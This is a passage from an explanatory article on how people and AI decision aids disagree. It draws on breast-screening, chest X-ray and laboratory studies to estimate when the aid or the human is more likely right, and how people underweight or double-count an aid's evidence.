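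| **Second human also disagrees with the AI system** | 6.1% of cases | 6.1% | 50% |
| **Second human agrees with the AI system** | 6.9% | 14.9% | 32% |
| **Either** | 13% | 21% | 38% |

When two humans disagreed with an AI system, they were therefore about as likely to be wrong as right. The pooled figures imply that the AI systems were right in 77% of cases and the unaided humans in about 69%. If all errors were independent at these rates, the AI system would have a 40% chance of being wrong when one human disagreed with it, close to the recorded 38%, and a 60% chance when two did. The second human's disagreement raised the chance by less than that because people tend to be misled by the same cases.

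Other figures in the study provide a check on the 50%. When the AI system was right, letting a second human break the tie was 15.9 percentage points more accurate than relying on a lone human. That gain can come only from cases in which the first human was wrong and the second was right. These make up 12.2% of all cases, which leaves 8.8% in which the AI system was right and both humans were wrong. When the AI system was wrong, the procedure was 17.2 points less accurate than a lone human, which by the same reasoning leaves 9.0% of cases in which both humans were right. The chance that the AI system is wrong is therefore 51% when both humans disagree with it, but only 24% when the second human agrees with it, compared with 32% in the table. The two calculations probably differ because they give different weights to cases on which people were divided. The 50% is more reliable than the 32%.

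The 38% is still an average over tasks that have little in common. For two of the datasets, the accuracies and the rate of disagreement are enough to calculate the chance that the AI system was wrong when it disagreed with one person. It was 13% for fake hotel reviews, where people were barely better than a coin toss, and 59% for book reviews, where people were more accurate than the AI system. If a new task's own disagreements can be counted, they are a better basis for an estimate than the 38%.

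Some of the AI errors in the pool were also "unsure" answers, which the researchers counted as incorrect in the datasets on colonoscopy and news headlines. The model judging headlines answered "unsure" for 65% of the true ones. A user who sees "unsure" probably wouldn't call that a disagreement.

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues simulated how correlation affects this procedure. If people's answers correlate strongly with each other and with the machine's, a human tiebreaker doesn't make the result better than both the machine alone and a majority vote of three humans, however accurate the people and the machine are. If people correlate strongly with each other but only weakly with the machine, the procedure can beat three humans even when the machine is somewhat less accurate than they are, because the machine is less likely to repeat their errors.

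Steyvers and colleagues had already built human–machine correlation into a Bayesian model in 2022, and the correlation of about 0.4 mentioned earlier comes from that work. The model estimates how strongly people's confidence is correlated with that of image classifiers, then weights the two accordingly. Unlike using a tiebreaker, fitting the model requires many matched records. But without such records, a workplace can't know in advance whether its tiebreakers will do better than the aid alone.

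### Who was right in breast screening

Matched records are still scarce in medicine. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports this scarcity in breast screening, where the number of cases needing further review depends on how often the software and the radiologists disagree.

The most informative recent figures come from *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), which used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres. Google's software replaced the second human reader. When it disagreed with the first reader, a pair of readers looked at the images and decided whether to recall the woman. At one centre, such a pair also reviewed cases that the first reader and the software had agreed to recall. The researchers knew which women were diagnosed with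 cancer in the following 39 months.

The pairs overruled the software's recall in 2,400 cases. The software was wrong in 2,307 of these, or 96%, and right in 93.

That count depended heavily on how long the researchers waited. The original screening found only 13 of the 93 cancers. Another 28 were found between screening rounds, and 52 at the next round, three years later. If the study had counted only cancers found at the original screening, the software would have been right in 13 of the 2,400 cases, or 0.5%, instead of 3.9%. Radiologists' decisions determine which cancers screening finds, so a study with short follow-up partly judges the software by the decisions of the people who disagreed with it.

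Even with long follow-up, counting the software as right whenever it recalled a woman who had cancer can overstate its accuracy. The software also marks suspicious areas, and experts knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these, the software had marked only other places. It was right to recall these women, but apparently for the wrong reason, and a radiologist who saw nothing in the marked area had judged that area correctly.

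The pairs saw the software's marks before they decided, and in some cases the first reader had also wanted to recall the woman, so the 96% is not quite the probability that the rest of this calculation is about. For an unaided reader, we can estimate that probability from the sensitivities and specificities given earlier from the larger study by Kelly and colleagues. At the base rate of 1.7%, and assuming that the software's and the reader's errors are independent among women with cancer and among women without it, the software is wrong in 91% of cases when only it recommends recall, and in 7% when only the first reader does.

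Those errors are unlikely to be independent among women with cancer, since some tumours are obvious and others are barely visible three years before diagnosis. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, so that the reader found no cancer that the software missed, the two figures would be 97% and 0%. The truth probably lies between these limits. In both kinds of disagreement, the "no" is far more likely to be right. The same was true in the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, where the figures were 99% and 1%. Those percentages are more extreme mainly because that study didn't count cancers that everyone missed.

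Disagreements can still point to cancers that people overlook. Kelly and colleagues compared the results of two human readers with those of one human reader and the software, before any panel review. The human and the software found 231 cancers that the two humans missed, and missed 40 that the two humans found.

Most of that advantage disappeared when people had to settle the disagreements. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the first reader or the software flagged 34% of the cancers that screening would otherwise have found only three years later, compared with 13% for two human readers. After people had settled the disagreements, the figures were 8% and 6%.

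If both kinds of mistake count equally, the pairs were right to be sceptical. Accepting all 2,400 of the recalls they rejected would have found 93 more cancers but also caused 2,307 more false alarms. To do better, they would have needed a way to tell the 93 from the rest. Earlier mammograms may have made this harder. Three quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to the pairs in the part of the study that used the software. The software doesn't analyse earlier images, and a reader who sees no change since the last visit has a reason to dismiss its flag, even though the flags were correct for these women.

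## How people respond when an aid disagrees with them

The London screening readers were right about 96% of the recalls they rejected, mainly because cancer is rare. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and the aid is more accurate than the person, a person who knows nothing else should instead take the aid's answer whenever they disagree. Laboratory experiments can create these conditions and measure what people do.

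### An aid that is right 93% of the time

In three experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, 113 people judged whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. After practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and they found out after every image whether their own answer was correct.

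A program generated the aid's answers from the true colour, without analysing the images, and added errors at random to give the intended accuracy. The aid's errors were therefore independent of the participants' errors, as the simple formula requires.

Working alone, participants were right about 84% of the time, and the aid was right 93% of the time. At these accuracies, a person and the aid would disagree on 21% of images, and the aid would be wrong in 28% of those disagreements. With the aid, participants reached about 90% accuracy. They would have reached 93% by copying it every time and about 95% by making ideal use of its answers.

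Bartlett and McCarley calculated the *d*′ that each person would have reached under each of seven rules for combining their judgements with the aid's. The table shows how far each rule's predictions were from the actual *d*′, averaged over the three experiments.

| Rule | Predicted *d*′ minus actual *d*′ |
|---|---|
| Weight both parties' graded evidence ideally | +1.00 |
| Weight both parties' graded evidence equally | +0.92 |
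| Move the cutoff by the ideal amount after the aid's answer | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either party does | +0.46 |
| Always follow the more accurate party | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin in each disagreement | −0.27 |

Only a coin toss would have performed clearly worse than the participants did. Following the aid in 93% of disagreements came closest to their performance, but they can't have been using that rule, because they contradicted the aid in much more than 7% of disagreements.

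Two other explanations fit the data about equally well. In one, people shift their cutoff towards the aid's answer, as in the contingent-criterion model, but only about half as far as they should. They should have contradicted this aid only when their own evidence was stronger than 13 to 1, but they did so when it was stronger than about 3.5 to 1. In the other, each person has a fixed probability of giving in to the aid, however strong their own evidence is. That probability can be anything from 0 to 100%.

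The value of an objection depends on which of these explanations is right. The aid would be wrong in about 46% of the cases where people overrule it if they shift their cutoffs half as far as they should, but in only 28% if they overrule it regardless of their evidence. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards the first explanation, partly because it doesn't require people to differ so widely.

In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants could have followed the aid when the number was high and trusted themselves when it was low, but they seem to have ignored the number. The aid raised their *d*′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in these experiments, and by 0.55 in the one without the number.

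Participants saw the aid's answer for a second before each image and never committed to an answer of their own, which limits the comparison with the earlier calculations. However, Bartlett and McCarley cite earlier evidence that people rely on an aid to a similar extent whether its answer comes before or after the image.

The habit of giving every aid a small weight does more harm when the aid is more accurate. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* describes an experiment with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People used the worst aid almost ideally and the better ones very inefficiently. In the weighted vote, the three aids should get weights of 0.41, 1.73 and 3.18, so a small weight is nearly right for the 60% aid but far too low for the 96% aid.

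### When the person and the aid see the same things

In those experiments the person and the aid had separate evidence. In an earlier experiment, a person and an automatic alarm both watched a system for faults. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, varied whether their information was independent, partly independent or dependent. The pair detected faults less well as their information overlapped more, and the alarm's benefits didn't always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large.

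Overlap lowers even an ideal Bayesian's accuracy, so the first result doesn't show that people handled the overlap badly. The second result is more suggestive, since an ideal user can ignore an unhelpful alarm. But participants were also doing a tracking task, and an alarm may have distracted them.

A 2022 experiment with a numerical detection task compared conditions in which the person's and the aid's observations were correlated and uncorrelated. People used the aid about as efficiently in both conditions, and a model in which people shift their cutoffs described both well. People may have allowed for the correlation, or their cutoffs may have been wrong in ways that happened to reduce their efficiency about equally in both conditions.

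### Keeping one's own answer

People are similarly reluctant to switch when the advice is real. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, when correct AI advice contradicted people, they adopted it 34% of the time. They rejected wrong advice 80% of the time.

People adopted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. Both rates largely reflect a habit of keeping one's own answer, which leads people to reject most advice whether it is correct or wrong, so neither rate alone is a good measure of judgement. The difference between the two rates is the evidence of skill.

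The AI systems in that pool were right and the person wrong in 21% of cases, while the person was right and the AI wrong in 13%. If the switching rates apply to those disagreements, people corrected their own mistakes in about 7% of all cases and gave up a correct answer in just under 3%, so their accuracy rose by about 4.5 percentage points. If they had always switched to the AI's answer, it would have risen by 8 points.

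At the same rates, the AI system was wrong in 43% of the disagreements in which people kept their own answer, compared with 38% of all disagreements. A person's refusal to switch was therefore only slightly stronger evidence that the AI system was wrong than the disagreement alone. In the four clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the AI system was also wrong in 43% of disagreements when people kept their own answer.

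### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

Switching rates don't show how strong each person's evidence was. To measure that, an experimenter needs the same person's probability for the same case, with and without the aid. Agarwal and colleagues collected such data in a study of 227 professional radiologists.

The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible finding, they reported a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

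Agarwal and colleagues used three designs, because each has a weakness that another avoids:

- In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each combination of information. Nobody saw a patient twice, so memory could not affect the results, but the same reader's two probabilities for a patient weren't available.
- In the second, 33 radiologists read 60 patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
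- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI system and then again with it. They couldn't confuse an earlier AI prediction with their own opinion, but a second look might have changed their answer anyway.

The aid was CheXpert, a 2019 chest X-ray model that uses only the image. Its accuracy score was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. This score is the chance that a patient with a finding is given a higher probability of having it than a patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Optimally combining the model's predictions with the radiologists' would have given a score of 0.88.

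When the radiologists saw the AI system's predictions, their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average their assessments became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. AI predictions helped radiologists when the system was confident that a finding was absent and hurt them when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that there was nothing to find. About 48% of the radiologists improved.

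Seeing uncertain predictions would not, on average, hurt the performance of a Bayesian with correct beliefs, who could always ignore them. The radiologists must therefore have made some mistake in using the predictions.

All these results depend on what counts as the correct answer. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists for probabilities and counted a finding as present if their average was above 50%. A radiologist who spotted something the panel missed would be marked wrong. The main results held under several other standards, including one that used only cases where the panel was clear.

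### Measuring the weight on each side's evidence

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the two weights described earlier, *b* for the AI system's evidence and *d* for the radiologist's own odds. If *O*<sub>own</sub> and *O*<sub>both</sub> are the odds a radiologist gives a finding without and with the AI system, and *L*<sub>A</sub> is the likelihood ratio of its prediction, the model is

$$\log O_{\text{both}}=b\,\log L_A+d\,\log O_{\text{own}}$$

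plus an error term. Weights of 1 are ideal only if *L*<sub>A</sub> is the ratio *given what the radiologist has already seen*. If the two sources overlap, that ratio differs from the one for the prediction taken alone.

They do overlap here. Among patients who all had a finding, and among patients who all lacked it, the unaided radiologists gave higher probabilities when the AI system did. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared three versions of the model, using 11,420 readings from the second and third designs:

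| How the model calculates the AI system's evidence | *b* | *d* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if the radiologist's reading had no connection with it | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Given the radiologist's reading of the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Given all the radiologist's readings and AI predictions for that patient | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

If a model is right, its errors should be unrelated to the AI system's predictions and to what other radiologists saw in the same X-ray. *J* measures how strongly the errors are related to these, so lower is better. The model that ignores the overlap fits far better than the other two, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

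The estimated weights imply that people hold strongly to their own opinions. Suppose the aid in the running example has evidence of 9 to 1 for a tumour, and the human has evidence of 4 to 1 against. At a base rate of 50%, a Bayesian who treats the evidence as independent would put the chance that the aid is wrong at 31%, as before. A person who gives the aid's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88 treats the aid's 9 to 1 as 1.8 to 1 and their own 4 to 1 as 3.4 to 1, and so concludes that the aid has a 66% chance of being wrong. The aid would need evidence of about 109 to 1 to change this person's mind.

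Overlap can justify weights below 1, but the ideal weights calculated earlier for a correlation of 0.4 favored the aid, with 0.88 for the aid and 0.47 for the human. The radiologists' weights were closer to the reverse. Even in the third version, which allows for the most overlap, they gave the AI system's evidence about half the weight they gave their own.

### How a cautious person can move the wrong way

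The same person can use an aid's evidence too little and also count part of it twice, because combining the evidence takes two steps. A person has to work out what the aid's answer adds to what they already know, and then decide how far to shift their belief. Someone can ignore the overlap between the aid's evidence and their own in the first step, and then shift their belief only a quarter as far as the result suggests.

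Enke and Zimmermann's 2019 paper *Correlation neglect in belief formation* is the standard reference for the first mistake. In the kind of problem they studied, people who ignore a positive correlation react too strongly. Amin and colleagues use an example to show how large the effect can be. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms in 1% of healthy people. If only one answer is known and it is "yes", the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the two are independent and both say "yes", the chance is 83%. But if both always reach their answer from the same evidence in the same way, the second "yes" adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%.

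In a more general setting, ignoring the overlap can also reverse the direction of the evidence. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients and the AI system gives one patient 30%. Taken alone, the 30% is evidence of about 3.9 to 1 in favour of the finding. But a radiologist has seen a shadow on the X-ray and puts the chance at 60%. If the AI system usually gives much higher figures when X-rays like this one show a real finding, its 30% is evidence against the finding. If that evidence is 2 to 1 against, the radiologist should go down to 43%. A radiologist who treats the 30% as separate evidence and uses the weights above would go up to 67%.

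Underweighting alone can't cause this. A person who gives full weight to their own evidence, and a weight between 0 and 1 to correctly calculated evidence from the aid, moves in the right direction but not far enough. If that changes their decision, a Bayesian would have made the same change. Overweighting also moves a person in the right direction, but it can move them too far.

When the AI system gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw them reported higher probabilities on average than radiologists who didn't. A Bayesian would have reported lower ones, and so would someone whose only error was giving the AI system too little weight.

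Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea further by sorting cases by how ignoring the overlap should affect a radiologist's step. They measured the change in the distance between the reported probability and the panel's answer (0 or 1), so a negative change is an improvement. The distance averaged 0.22 over the whole experiment.

| Step implied by ignoring the overlap | Expected effect of AI predictions | Share of cases | Actual change | Model that ignores overlap | Model that allows for it |
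|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right direction, not too large** | Helpful | 25% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.143 |
| **Right direction, too large** | Ambiguous | 52% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| **Wrong direction** | Harmful | 23% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.060 |

Both models give the AI system's evidence a low weight, but only the one that ignores the overlap predicts harm in the last row. All three of its predicted changes have the right sign but are much too small, so the model probably leaves something out. Weighted by the shares of cases, the actual changes add up to nearly zero, which fits the lack of any average gain.

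When the AI system was confident that nothing was there, the radiologists' probabilities fell and became more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether radiologists only revise upwards, perhaps because they fear being sued for a missed finding, but that can't explain this result.

Given these radiologists' mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best way to divide the work is to send most of the cases that need a human to one who *can't* see the AI system's prediction. The result may be different for other aids. CheXpert is an old system, and underweighting a stronger system's predictions would do more harm.

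### When ignoring overlap does harm

Amin and colleagues ask when a person who ignores the *overlap*, λ, would be better off with no aid. The overlap is the share of the AI system's cues that the person already has. Their main model uses cues, like the model described earlier, but it is about estimating a quantity rather than answering yes or no, and it measures error as the squared distance from the truth.

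Let τ<sub>H</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub> be the amounts of evidence that the person and the AI system have, and τ<sub>0</sub> the amount in the prior. A person working alone has an expected squared error of 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>). One who treats all the AI system's cues as new has an error of

$$\frac1T+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2},\qquad T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$$

The first term is the error if the sources were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Suppose τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> are both 1, so the person's error alone is 0.50. The AI system has half as much evidence as the person, and the person already has 80% of that evidence. If the person treats the two sources as independent, using the AI system raises the error to 0.53. If the person allows for the overlap, the error falls to 0.49.

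Comparing the two expressions shows that the AI system helps this person only if

$$\tau_A>(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$$

If the person already has less than half of the AI system's cues, the right-hand side is negative and even a weak system helps. Above one half, a weak system mostly repeats what the person knows, and the harm from counting it twice exceeds the benefit of the new cues. A strong enough system can still help, but at some point it does better alone than with a person who misuses its answers. With τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> equal to 1, the best arrangement depends on τ<sub>A</sub> as follows:

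| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with the AI system is best | AI system alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never | Below 1.71 | Above 1.71 |
| 67% | Below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.11 | Above 1.11 |
| 80% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

In this example, the combination is never best once the overlap exceeds 75%. Amin and colleagues suggest reducing the overlap by training AI systems to predict what people miss. They also suggest teaching people to separate an aid's new information from what they already know.

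For yes/no questions, Kong and colleagues add a second quantity, *trust*, which is the fraction of the proper weight that a person gives the AI system's evidence. A person with full trust who ignores overlap can be worse off with a weak AI system if the overlap is above 50%. With trust β, the threshold is 1 − β/2. At a trust of 0.285, the threshold rises to 86%, because the person gives the repeated evidence too little weight for it to do much harm.

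Kong and colleagues estimated that value for 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. It is close to the radiologists' 0.26, although the tasks and definitions differ. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but GPT-4o alone would still have been more accurate. Correcting people's trust would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

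Low trust can therefore protect people from a weak aid that repeats what they know, but with a strong aid it mainly leads them to underuse good evidence. Kong and colleagues were much less able to tell whether people noticed the overlap. Someone who noticed it should change how much weight they give the aid as the overlap changes, but there was too little overlap in this experiment for the difference to show clearly.

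### Whether people reason badly or have the wrong beliefs

People who underuse an aid may be reasoning correctly from mistaken beliefs about it, a possibility that Agarwal and colleagues leave open. A weight of 0.26 would be right for an AI system so overconfident that its "90%" should be read as 64%. A radiologist who wrongly believed that the system used different features of the X-ray than they did could also reasonably treat its evidence as independent of their own.

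Believing that an aid is weak isn't enough to justify discounting its reported probabilities. Kong and colleagues' model implies that a weak but well-calibrated aid reports probabilities close to 50%, which already carry little weight. Discounting is justified only if the person believes that the aid's probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%.

Mistaken beliefs about one's own accuracy would have a similar effect. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, a participant who was right 84% of the time but believed it was 95% would have good reason, given that belief, to overrule an aid that was right 93% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more correctly gained more from the AI system. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would gain.

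Ignorance of the *aid's* accuracy is a less convincing explanation. Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew how accurate the aid was and saw the correct answer after every image. The radiologists saw a summary of CheXpert's performance and 50 worked examples, and only 16% of those who took part said afterwards that it was inaccurate. Still, people can know how often an aid is right overall without knowing how often it is right when it disagrees with them, which is the figure they need.

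Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, varied how much people knew about the aid. They asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Each participant gave a probability, saw an AI system's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise the probability. Half of the participants also learned how the system was trained, how accurate it was overall, and how often it gave each verdict for people over and under 21.

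In both groups, people hardly revised a confident opinion when the AI system confirmed it, and they made their largest revisions when the system contradicted a confident opinion. The pattern also held when Kovach and colleagues split the participants by their beliefs about the system's accuracy.

Updating by likelihood ratios normally works differently, because the size of the change depends on the starting probability. Evidence of 4 to 1 raises a probability of 50% to 80%, but it raises 5% only to 17%. Kovach and colleagues found that two other rules predicted people's answers better than the weighted log-odds equation that Agarwal and colleagues use. Under one of these rules, a person moves part of the way from their own belief to the nearest belief that fits the verdict. Someone who already agrees with the verdict therefore doesn't move, although independent agreement is evidence that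 they are right.

The estimate of 0.26 may therefore summarise behaviour that follows some other rule. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since the radiologists saw probabilities and the people judging ages saw only a verdict. Agarwal and colleagues also report that a more flexible model gave nearly the same decision boundaries as the log-odds equation.

Kovach and colleagues add that when people don't know how an aid produces its answers, there is no single correct Bayesian response to compare theirs with. Two careful people with different assumptions about the aid could reasonably revise their judgments by different amounts. The data from the radiologists rule out Bayesian updating with correct beliefs, but they can't show whether the radiologists held wrong beliefs or updated incorrectly.

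A record of past disagreements could correct a person's mistaken belief about how often the aid is wrong when it disagrees with them, but it might not help someone who knows the record and still doesn't use it. An experimenter could tell these two problems apart by asking people, before they see any cases, how often the aid will be wrong when they disagree. Someone who answers 60% and usually keeps their own answer is acting on a belief that the record can test. But a person who answers 30% needs some further reason, specific to the cases they see, to keep their own answer most of the time, and the outcomes would show whether that reason was a good one.
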